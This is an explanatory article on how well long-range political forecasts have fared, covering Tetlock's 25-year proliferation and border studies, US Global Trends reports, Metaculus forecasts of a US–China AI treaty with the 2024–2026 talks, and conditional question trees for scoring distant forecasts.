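In 2015 Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that accuracy in the project had "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser checked this claim in a review for Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker, and found that the "long-term" forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 book were mostly made three to five years ahead. Only a few ten-year forecasts had come due, and no 25-year ones. Accuracy also fell less between the short and long horizons than Muehlhauser had assumed from the claim.

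### The scored 25-year forecasts

Tetlock had also asked small groups to forecast up to 25 years ahead, and the last of the forecast periods ended in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988, 13 people estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a slightly different list of 21. The 1997 group also estimated the probability of 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation. Everyone gave separate probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years, spending about a minute on each country.

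India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Five of the 42 proliferation questions resolved "yes" within 25 years, with Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice because both groups answered questions on them. Nine of the 40 border questions also resolved "yes" in that time, including those on Sudan, Kosovo, and Russia and Ukraine.

Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they said they had worked or written on the subject. That gave 15 proliferation experts over the two years and nine border experts. The table compares their Brier scores with those of the other participants, who were highly educated generalists. The "base rate" columns show the score for giving every question a probability equal to the share of events that turned out to happen, which nobody could have known beforehand.

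| Horizon | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| All | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.07 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups beat the base rate overall on both subjects, which is strong evidence that some people can forecast more than five years ahead. They also beat the no-change forecast, which scored 0.12 on nuclear weapons and 0.23 on borders at 25 years.

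The proliferation experts were clearly better forecasters than the generalists. The experts gave an average probability of 72% for countries that went on to test a weapon within 25 years and 9% for the other countries, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. When the experts put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. One expert wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away, and North Korea tested a weapon nine years later.

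On borders, the experts were no more accurate than the other participants, and error grew with time 2.5 times as fast as on proliferation. Both groups' forecasts were about a third better than the base rate at ten years, but only about a seventh better at 25 years. The log score at 25 years was 0.51, while a constant forecast of the base rate would have scored 0.53. Participants had given some borders that later changed a 0% chance of changing, which the log score penalizes heavily.

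### What the study can support

The results on nuclear weapons depend on just three countries. There were 126 proliferation questions, counting each horizon separately, and ten resolved "yes": five about Pakistan, three about North Korea and two about India. The statistical test of the experts' advantage treats all 126 as independent observations, so the advantage is less certain than the test implies.

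The answer scale was also too coarse for rare events. Participants could choose only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and Tetlock and colleagues had told them to choose 0% if they thought the chance was closer to 0% than to 10%. As a result, 65% of answers were 0%. An expert who thought a country had a 4% chance of building a bomb and one who thought it had no chance would both have answered 0%. To avoid infinite log scores, the researchers replaced each 0% with 1%.

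They had also chosen the questions to give forecasters a fair chance, keeping only subjects on which between 5% and 25% of cases changed over 25 years. A treaty with a steady 5% chance each year would have been too likely to qualify. They concede that whatever predictability they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts were still ahead whether the hard cases were only the three countries that tested weapons or also included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. That is a good answer to the objection that the questions were easy because anyone who read a good newspaper in 1997 could have ruled out Sweden and Brazil. It doesn't show that the experts would do as well in another period, and the study's border questions show that an advantage can easily disappear when the subject changes.

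The researchers also rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. If Iran had become a nuclear power in 2008, the experts' advantage would have grown slightly. In 1997 the proliferation experts estimated a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years, and the generalists estimated 13%. The experts scored better because there was no nuclear war, but they would have scored worse than the generalists if one had broken out. Any ranking of forecasters on an unprecedented event has this weakness, since a single occurrence can reverse it.

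Participants gave probabilities of nuclear war within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years, so their answers can be checked for consistency without waiting for the outcome. The experts' averages imply a yearly risk of about 0.5% over 10, 25 and 100 years, and 0.7% over 50. The generalists' averages imply 1.4% a year over 10 years but 0.5% over 100. Unless the generalists expected the risk to fall sharply, they did not allow enough for the longer period.

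Forecasts about proliferation and borders showed the same tendency. If an event that hasn't happened yet has the same chance of happening each year, someone who gives it a 10% chance within five years should give it 19% within ten and 41% within 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for the shortest period raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this, and the proliferation experts came closest to these figures. Anyone can check a treaty forecast this way today by asking the same forecaster about several deadlines.

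Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy on both subjects, and helped most 25 years ahead. A more elaborate method, which gives weight to information that only some forecasters have, was the most accurate at 5 and 10 years. At 25 years a plain average was slightly better, perhaps because the forecasters' disagreements at that range were mostly noise.

### Whether a treaty is more like a bomb or a border

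None of the forecasting questions concerned a treaty, so their relevance depends on which of their subjects a treaty resembles. A government can build and test a nuclear bomb largely on its own decision, after years of preparation that outsiders can partly see. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a few questions might reproduce most of the experts' judgement: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels its existence is threatened, and whether allies could reassure it or sanctions, strikes or aid could persuade it to stop. The answers change slowly, which helps explain why the forecasts held up.

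Borders change through wars, the collapse of states, and bargains between governments. The outcome depends on how at least two parties respond to each other, and Tetlock and colleagues think researchers have found fewer durable principles for forecasting such changes. Reaching a treaty looks more like changing a border, because rivals have to consent to it. A treaty could even have resolved some of the border questions, since they counted changes made through political negotiation.

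Forecasting a treaty is in some ways like forecasting a nuclear test. Outsiders can see whether governments have a negotiating mandate, whether a consensus rule gives an opponent a veto, and whether anyone has a way to verify compliance. These facts let specialists rule out many agreements for years ahead. Leaving a treaty is even more like testing a bomb, because one government can do it alone. But there is no advance probability of the INF Treaty withdrawal to score, so there is little evidence that specialists can forecast withdrawals as well as they forecast nuclear tests.

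On balance, the border results seem the better guide to whether rivals will reach a treaty. They suggest that ten-year forecasts can beat the base rate by a useful margin, that 25-year forecasts can barely beat it, and that specialists may do no better than well-informed generalists. Even this may be too optimistic for a treaty on a new subject. The researchers could list 40 existing disputes and count how many led to a change, but no such list exists for a kind of treaty that governments have never signed.

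### Old forecasts that nobody can check

Outside Tetlock's projects, Muehlhauser looked for records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

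Forecasts of quantities were easier to judge. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But even precise forecasts could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, and two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can measure their calibration. Few of the old exercises included a simple benchmark, and as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known ones ever scored them. Open Philanthropy paid for a new study of old long-range forecasts, but its results were hard to learn from because the researcher had treated each forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, which produced odd verdicts.

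Muehlhauser found one more encouraging piece of evidence in an unpublished report by the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before a yes/no question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the likelier side. Superforecasters were much better than chance, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but the evidence covers only one year.

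### Global Trends

The US National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the intelligence agencies, published a *Global Trends* report about every four years from 1997 to 2021. Each looked 15 to 20 years ahead. The reports gave no probabilities, but the early ones made claims definite enough to compare with events. In *Global Trends 2010* (1997), officials and outside experts described what they considered most likely and deliberately left out surprises. The table lists five of their expectations about relations between governments.

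| Expected in 1997 | What happened | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| A Palestinian state by 2010, in practice if not in law | No state and no settlement | Probably not |
| India will stay out of the nuclear test ban and a fissile material treaty | It has joined neither, and the second doesn't exist | Yes |
| North Korea will be transformed within 15 years, ending military tension | It tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 and shelled a South Korean island in 2010 | No |
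| China and Taiwan are unlikely to settle their dispute by 2010 | They did not | Yes |
| NATO will grow and remain Europe's main military alliance | It grew from 16 members to 28 | Yes |

The council was right on three of the five. A no-change forecast would have been right on four, missing only the growth of NATO. If each expectation is read as a 90% chance, the council's average Brier score was 0.33, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Giving no change a 90% chance each time would have scored 0.17. Five statements are too few to prove much, and a different selection could give a different result. But both of the council's errors were forecasts that a long-running conflict would end.

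The forecast about North Korea reflected a common view. According to the National Security Archive, most members of a 1997 CIA panel that included outside experts doubted that the country could last another five years in its current state. Tetlock and colleagues use North Korea to show how two people can reach the same probability for opposite reasons. One thinks the regime has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of building a bomb by 2007. The other thinks it has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of building a bomb by then. Both put the chance of a bomb at 18%, so they get the same score, although the first understood the regime's intentions and the second its staying power.

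### Cooperation by 2015

In *Global Trends 2015* (2000), the National Intelligence Council revised some of its earlier views. It now expected at best a "cold peace" between Israel and its adversaries, and it admitted having missed the financial crisis of 1997–98. That crisis had already begun in Asia when the council reissued its first report in November 1997, with a note that the report's judgements still stood.

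In a section on international cooperation, the new report listed subjects where cooperation would probably work and subjects where results would be mixed. The council expected success in protecting the ozone layer, and in 2007 governments agreed to phase out another group of harmful chemicals sooner than planned. It expected mixed results on greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States, and governments adopted the Paris Agreement in December 2015.

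"Mixed results" would have fitted almost any outcome short of complete success, though. The council used the same label for enlarging the UN Security Council, which didn't happen at all, and for getting major states to join an International Criminal Court. The court opened in 2002 with Britain, France and Germany as members but without the United States, Russia and China.

The report's forecast on arms control was more definite. The council thought the prospects for more bilateral arms control between major powers "probably will be dim" for 15 years, according to International Information Programs, a US State Department service. It also expected new agreements to contain only limited verification. The United States and Russia signed two treaties on long-range warheads, one in 2002 that had no verification measures of its own and New START in 2010, which had inspections and data exchanges.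 So the council was mostly wrong about the number of treaties and half right about their contents. If "probably" meant 70%, the forecast of no significant new treaty has a Brier score of 0.49.

The council did better on the size of Russia's long-range nuclear force, which it expected to fall below 2,500 warheads by 2015. Under New START's counting rules, Russia declared 1,648 deployed warheads in September 2015. In 2000, Russia's shortage of money already pointed to a smaller force, with or without a treaty. The council wrote that it could be fairly confident about population and natural resources, but that its judgements about governance and conflict were more speculative because they depended on governments' decisions. Its population forecast for 2015, 7.2 billion, was within 4% of the actual figure.

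### Assessments of the series and its end

In 2012 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and Tetlock wrote about the series in *Foreign Policy*. The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) reproduces part of their article. They noted that some predictions were specific, such as Saddam Hussein's fall by 2010, and others generic, such as a world with several great powers by 2025. The Saddam forecast came true because the United States invaded Iraq. Horowitz and Tetlock doubted that anyone could do much better than chance 15 to 20 years ahead, but wanted the council to give explicit probabilities so that people could find out. Tetlock's later 25-year study suggests that they were somewhat too pessimistic, at least about slow-moving subjects.

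Other critics were harsher. NightWatch, a security newsletter carried by Townhall, called the 1997 report's language vague, imprecise and centred on an undefined word, "agendas". The Washington Times (2012) criticised the 2000 report for not mentioning a possible terrorist attack on American soil. That isn't quite fair, since the council had written that some terrorists would try to use chemical or biological weapons against the United States itself, though it had not foreseen anything like the hijackings of September 2001.

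*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…*, a reply to Horowitz and Tetlock on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, questioned whether accuracy was the right test. If officials act on a warning and prevent the event, the forecast will look wrong. This is a fair objection to judging a warning by one outcome, but it doesn't explain the error about North Korea, where the council expected tension to end and it continued.

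Later reports avoided the problem by not predicting. The chairman of the National Intelligence Council wrote in *Global Trends 2025* (2008) that the report was not "an exercise in prediction or crystal ball-gazing". The seventh report, on 2040, also disclaimed specific predictions. Describing several possible futures may help officials to prepare. In QOSHE's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, Paul Pillar, a former member of the council, credits earlier reports with raising the possibility of pandemics and increased migration. But nobody can score the accuracy of a report that raises possibilities without saying how likely they are.

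There may be no more Global Trends reports to score. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, abolished the group that wrote them (Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reported the cuts). Her office, ODNI, said that a draft of the 2025 report had broken professional standards to promote a political agenda. Former officials instead told the New York Times that the report's material on climate change had become an obstacle for the administration, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. The intelligence agencies still publish a yearly threat assessment, but the March 2026 edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), deals mainly with the next twelve months.

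## Forecasts of an AI treaty by 2030, 2035 and 2040

A few dozen people on Metaculus have forecast whether the United States and China will have a treaty on artificial intelligence by 2040. The two governments have never negotiated one. Most proposals for such a treaty concern training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, for example, examines an agreement to regulate these runs so that nobody builds a system whose goals conflict with those of its makers.

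Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which opened on 12 March 2024, covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". Forecasters give a separate probability for each of several years. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* covers the same kind of treaty, but the US and China only have to sign it. Metaculus resolved the 2025 part of the first question on 1 January 2025, so a forecast for 2030 apparently covers the period up to the start of 2030.

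| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are party to a treaty | October 2024 | – | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are party to a treaty | July 2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are party to a treaty | August 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Both have signed a treaty | January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Both have signed a treaty | August 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

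The August 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which groups the two questions, and they had not changed by October.

Two other questions, both on Metaculus, have drawn more forecasters. On the first, in June 2026, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance that the two countries would sign a treaty before 2030 limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of thinking. On the second, 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance of an agreement before 2029 to limit the development of frontier AI, the most advanced models.

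Only one part of these questions has been scored. Forecasters gave about a 1% chance that the two countries would be party to a treaty by 2025, and the countries were not. The forecasters' baseline score was 98.2 out of 100, roughly what a constant forecast of 1% would have received, but anyone who knew that the governments were not negotiating could have done as well.

### The chance in each year

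The cumulative-probability formula used earlier converts these forecasts into hazard rates. For the October 2024 forecasts, the rate averages 4.2% a year up to 2030, 3.4% up to 2035 and 3.0% up to 2040. Each longer average includes the earlier years, so these averages understate how much the rate falls over time. The next table separates the periods and assumes a constant rate within each.

| Forecast | Yearly chance until 2030 | 2030 to 2034 | 2035 to 2039 |
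|---|---|---|---|
| Party, October 2024 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Party, July 2025 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Party, August 2025 | 3.9% | 2.2% | – |
| Signed, January 2025 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Signed, August 2025 | 6.6% | 4.1% | 3.6% |

The forecasts from October 2024 imply that a treaty was half as likely in a given year of the late 2030s, if there was still none by then, as in a given year before 2030. The 1/(n + 2) rule used earlier gives similar forecasts without any information about AI or China. Applied year after year to an event that has not happened in n years, it gives a chance of T/(n + 1 + T) that the event happens within T years. With n = 24, that is 17% by 2030, 29% by 2035 and 38% by 2040, compared with the forecasters' 20%, 30% and 37%.

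The number 24 was chosen to fit the forecasts. Counting only the ten years before the forecast would give 32%, 48% and 58%. Still, a rule with one adjustable number reproduces all three forecasts fairly closely, so they show little sign of knowledge about this particular treaty. The forecasters may still have had such knowledge, since a specialist could weigh the evidence and arrive at the same figures.

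More informative forecasts would give different chances for different years. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a forecaster who thought that only a successor would sign a treaty would put almost all of the chance before 2030 in 2029. Others expect a sudden change of opinion. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS* tries to forecast when policy elites in the two countries will become alarmed about AI, on the view that an agreement depends on their alarm. A steady 4% a year could be the average of almost no chance before a frightening incident and a 20% chance a year after it. Forecasts for deadlines five years apart can't show which of these patterns the forecasters had in mind.

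Forecasts on unrelated questions also imply similar yearly rates. The 9% chance of an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 is equivalent to 3.6% a year. A Manifold market, which Mantic reproduces, put the chance of an international moratorium on frontier AI by the end of 2033 at 23%, or about 3% a year over eight years. The moratorium would have to be binding or enforced, which is much harder to achieve than a treaty that only monitors AI development. Very few people have traded on this market. Forecasters who give such different events nearly the same yearly chance may be giving a standard answer for "unlikely, but possible".

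The shorter time remaining explains most of the fall in the "party" forecasts between October 2024 and August 2025. The forecasts fell from 20% to 16% for 2030 and from 30% to 25% for 2035. At a constant hazard rate, they would have fallen to 17% and 27%. The same rate would give about 12% for 2030 by December 2026. A forecast of 20% at that date would imply about 7% a year, as high as the earlier rate for ten negotiations that each had a formal mandate.

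### Signing a treaty and being party to one

A country usually becomes party to a treaty only after ratifying it, so signing should be more likely than becoming a party. The United States and China signed the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, but neither has ratified it.

Even so, the wording doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Around the start of 2025, the forecast for being party to a treaty by 2030 was 57% of the forecast for signing one, and for 2040 it was 52%. Delays in ratification should matter less for the later date. If ratification always took two years and never failed, the figures would be about 65% for 2030 and 94% for 2040. Failed ratifications would lower both in about the same proportion, so the ratio should still rise with time. A well-informed person answering both questions probably wouldn't give forecasts whose ratio falls.

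Different people may have answered the two questions, and both crowds were small. The forecast for signing by 2030 dropped from 35% to 26% between January and August 2025, while the number of forecasters rose from 19 to 26. If the forecast was a plain median, seven newcomers with low forecasts could have caused the drop without anyone changing their mind, provided that about a third of the original group had already said 26% or less. The shorter time left would by itself have lowered the forecast only to 32%.

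To make the four Metaculus questions comparable, the table gives the chance, as of June 2026, that each event happens before 2030. The first three figures assume that each question's hazard rate stayed constant.

| Event before 2030 | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both have signed a treaty that controls or monitors AI development | 26 | 22% |
| Both are party to such a treaty | 22 | 13% |
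| They reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development | 144 | 12% |
| They sign a treaty limiting AGI | 110 | 5% |

The 5% and 22% forecasts are compatible, because a treaty could monitor AI without limiting AGI. The first and third rows are harder to reconcile, because an agreement to limit frontier AI gets a lower probability than a signed treaty, even though it need not be a treaty. For both figures to be right, there must be at least a 10% chance of a treaty that controls or monitors AI development without limiting the most advanced models. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the small crowd on the first question was more hopeful than the larger crowd on the third.

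The probability also depends on which countries must take part. Forecasters have given a 46% chance that at least three G7 countries will join a new international organisation on AI safety before 2029 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11*, 2025), compared with 9% for a US–China agreement by the same date. The organisation would not have to include China or impose any limits. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, but no major Western democracy joined.

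### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The most significant came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement.

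The "party" forecasts on Metaculus stayed at 20%, 30% and 37% between October and December 2024, despite the Biden–Xi statement and Trump's election victory. The effects of the two events may have cancelled out, or forecasters may have thought neither relevant. With so few participants, it is also quite possible that nobody returned to update their forecast.

Talks resumed in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, although the Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier. Trump and Xi then met in Washington for three days. As the meetings began, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Xi said that AI must always stay under human control (Roytburg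 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The Chinese government's version was nearly identical but used the term "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". However, neither government explained which incidents it was for or what they would have to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). As of 11 November, the two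 sides were still setting up the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". He also said he would not allow "strong regulations that seek to control and suppress SI" (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Three days before the summit, the United States had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

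| Date | What the governments undertook | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | To keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Any formal commitment or means of checking |
| September 2026 | To hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents | What counts as an incident, and what each must report |
| November 2026 | To keep humans involved in major military action, by Bessent's account | What counts as "involved" and "major", and how to check |
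| November 2026 | To have minimum guardrails, by Trump's account | What the guardrails are |

None of these announcements is a treaty, and none limits how either country develops AI. The promise on military AI concerns how armed forces use the technology, so even if it were binding, it would not clearly count as controlling AI development. Compliance would also be hard to check. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), one professional forecaster gave a 70% chance that China would build neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, into its nuclear command systems by 2028, but only a 15% chance that such a step would become public. For the United States, the figures were 60% and 35%. A military could also use AI to rank targets and still claim that a human had made the decision.

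A loosely worded forecast, such as that the two countries would "agree on AI safety rules" in 2026, might have come true in Shenzhen because of the guardrails, much as North Korea's promise to work towards denuclearization could have counted as agreeing to disarm. Mantic reproduces a stricter question, which asks whether the two governments will commit by the end of 2027 to a shared technical benchmark for AI safety. None of the announcements mentions such a benchmark.

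### How far the news should have moved the forecasts

The available copies of the Metaculus questions date from October 2025 and June 2026, before the new dialogue, so they can't show whether forecasters reacted to it. A forecaster who gave a treaty by 2030 a 12% chance, and thought the dialogue was 1.5 times as likely if a treaty was coming as it was otherwise, should have raised the forecast to 17%. A forecaster who thought it was twice as likely should have raised the forecast to 21%.

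Even 1.5 may be too high. The Geneva dialogue led to no treaty, and before the September meeting the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, wrote that no one should expect one to come out of it. Trump's refusal to allow strong regulation is evidence against a treaty, and the new chip restrictions are weaker evidence against one. But CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, although the summit had produced no major breakthrough. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in June 1963 and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August. However, they had been negotiating a test ban for five years by then, and the United States and China have not begun negotiating an AI treaty.

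It would also be hard to tell whether the Shenzhen summit had caused a rise from 12% to 17%. Between July and August 2025, the forecast for being party to a treaty by 2035 fell from 30% to 25%, which could have resulted from a few people joining or changing their minds.

### Whether the figures are useful

One reason to publish the forecasts is to test extreme views. Someone who thinks a treaty is nearly certain by 2030, or practically impossible, disagrees with every crowd that has answered and should be able to explain what the others have missed. The forecasts also fit what some specialists have written. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years that will not produce a single arms-control treaty. One reason is that neither the US nor China has a body with clear authority to evaluate dangerous models. The US process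 is voluntary and contested, and in Beijing at least seven agencies and the military share responsibility. A forecaster can make this testable by estimating how much the chance of a treaty would rise if Beijing appointed one evaluator.

Numerical forecasts also make disagreements easier to see. Someone who gives a signed treaty a 22% chance and someone who gives an AGI-limiting treaty a 5% chance could both call a treaty "unlikely". By comparing their figures, they can find out whether they disagree about China and the United States or only about what the treaty would contain.

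The disagreement doesn't matter for some decisions. If a foundation would fund research on verifying an AI treaty as long as the chance of one by 2030 were above 3%, any of the four Metaculus figures would justify the grant. A company that would change its plans only if a treaty were more likely than not could ignore all four. But the figures are too uncertain to help someone whose decision changes at 10% or 15%, and the wording of the question matters as much to that person as the number.

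One reason to doubt these forecasts is that few people made them. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, ran a workshop on AI policy with about 20 participants. Five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned that the forecasts had only "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them. Questions about a treaty drew more people, but sometimes only a few more. Eleven forecasters on Metaculus gave a US–China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The first condition was met and no treaty followed. Metaculus annulled the other forecast, so its accuracy can't be checked.

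Forecasters also have no earlier US–China treaties on AI to count as a starting point. The professionals in Wehsener and colleagues' project estimated the risk of a Chinese military clash by counting earlier clashes, including those on the Indian border, and then adjusting for recent events. Even with that record, they debated at length whether a deadly fight in 2020 met the question's rules, because nobody could establish which side of the border it happened on. Forecasters of an AI treaty have to count something else, and their choice largely determines the answer, as the difference between counting 10 years and 24 years showed.

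The outcome in 2030 will also do little to show which forecasts were better. If there is no treaty by then, that will favour a forecast of 5% over one of 20% by only 1.19 to 1. Most of the decisions that the forecasts might have informed will also have been made by then.

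## Question trees and near-term proxies for long-range treaty forecasts

Before 2035, researchers can test someone who forecasts an AI treaty by that year. They can score the person on proxy questions, which resolve within a year or two and whose answers should change the probability of the treaty. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, finds such questions. A conditional tree is a diagram whose branches show whether near-term events happen. Each path ends in a new probability for the distant event.

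### Building a tree

The procedure starts with a distant event defined precisely enough to resolve. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance, a little below the last published crowd forecast, that the United States and China will both be party to a treaty controlling AI development before 2035. The other numbers in this example are invented.

The forecaster then looks for nearer events that would change the 20%. For example, the two governments might hold a joint exercise by the end of 2028 in checking how much computing power a training run used. McCaslin and colleagues told the people they interviewed to name only events with at least a 10% chance, because an event that almost certainly won't happen is a poor guide even if it would change the forecast a lot. An internal team that included the interviewers then wrote the resolution criteria.

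Next come the conditional forecasts. The forecaster gives the joint exercise a 30% chance, and the treaty a 45% chance if the exercise takes place. These figures determine the chance of a treaty without the exercise, x, because the overall 20% has to be the weighted average of the two branches:

0.20 = 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × x, so x = 9.3%.

Some combinations of probabilities are impossible. If the forecaster had given the exercise a 50% chance, the branch with the exercise would by itself have contributed 22.5%, more than the overall probability. Forecasters in the study often gave inconsistent probabilities like these at first, and the survey prompted them to revise.

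The forecaster can now calculate how much knowing the answer would improve the forecast. An honest 20% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.160, which is also the variance of a yes/no event with that probability. Once the forecaster knows whether the exercise took place, the expected score falls to 0.30 × 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.093 × 0.907 = 0.133. The proxy therefore removes about 17% of the variance. The forecaster can rank the candidate questions by repeating this calculation for each one.

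If the exercise has taken place by the end of 2028, the 30% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.49 and the forecaster moves to 45% on the treaty. If it has not, the forecast scores 0.09 and the forecaster moves to 9.3%.

Proxies are usually worth less together than the sum of their separate values, because their answers provide overlapping information. To account for this, McCaslin and colleagues asked for forecasts on all sixteen combinations of answers to their four best questions.

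### The value of information

The study's own measure uses the log score instead of the Brier score. For a distant event U and a proxy c, the value of information is

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U)),

where P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens, and

D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new probability a is from an old one b. VOI is how much learning the answer to the proxy question is expected to improve a forecaster's log score on the distant event. In the treaty example, D is 0.159 if the exercise happens and 0.043 if it does not, so VOI is 0.30 × 0.159 + 0.70 × 0.043 = 0.078.

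People who are nearly certain about the distant event have little to learn, so their VOI is always small. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide VOI by the maximum possible for the same starting forecast, which is the gain from learning U itself: −P(U) ln P(U) − P(not U) ln P(not U). For a 20% forecast the maximum is 0.500, and the exercise's VOI is 15.5% of that, close to the 17% from the Brier score.

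All the inputs are the forecaster's own beliefs. If the 45% is wrong, the ranking of questions will be wrong too.

### The study of AI risk

The institute also tried the method on a question harder to forecast than a treaty: whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, and turned their ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each one in a shortlist. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated some of the AI questions with the most users on Metaculus and Manifold.

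The average new question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not significant (p = .10). The most informative question, which scored 6.34% of the maximum, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people without the world's response noticeably reducing the risk. A popular question about restrictions on computing power scored 0.13%.

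The average new question for 2030 was about nine times as informative as the popular ones, but it was still worth only about 1.2% of the maximum, so even a good one would have left the superforecasters' views nearly unchanged. The top question also ranked first because of one person's strong opinion, and no difference between individual new questions was statistically significant. The popular questions were a weak comparison because their writers mostly hadn't meant them as indicators of anything else. The study is decent evidence that looking for informative questions helps, but it didn't test whether hour-long interviews are the best way to find them.

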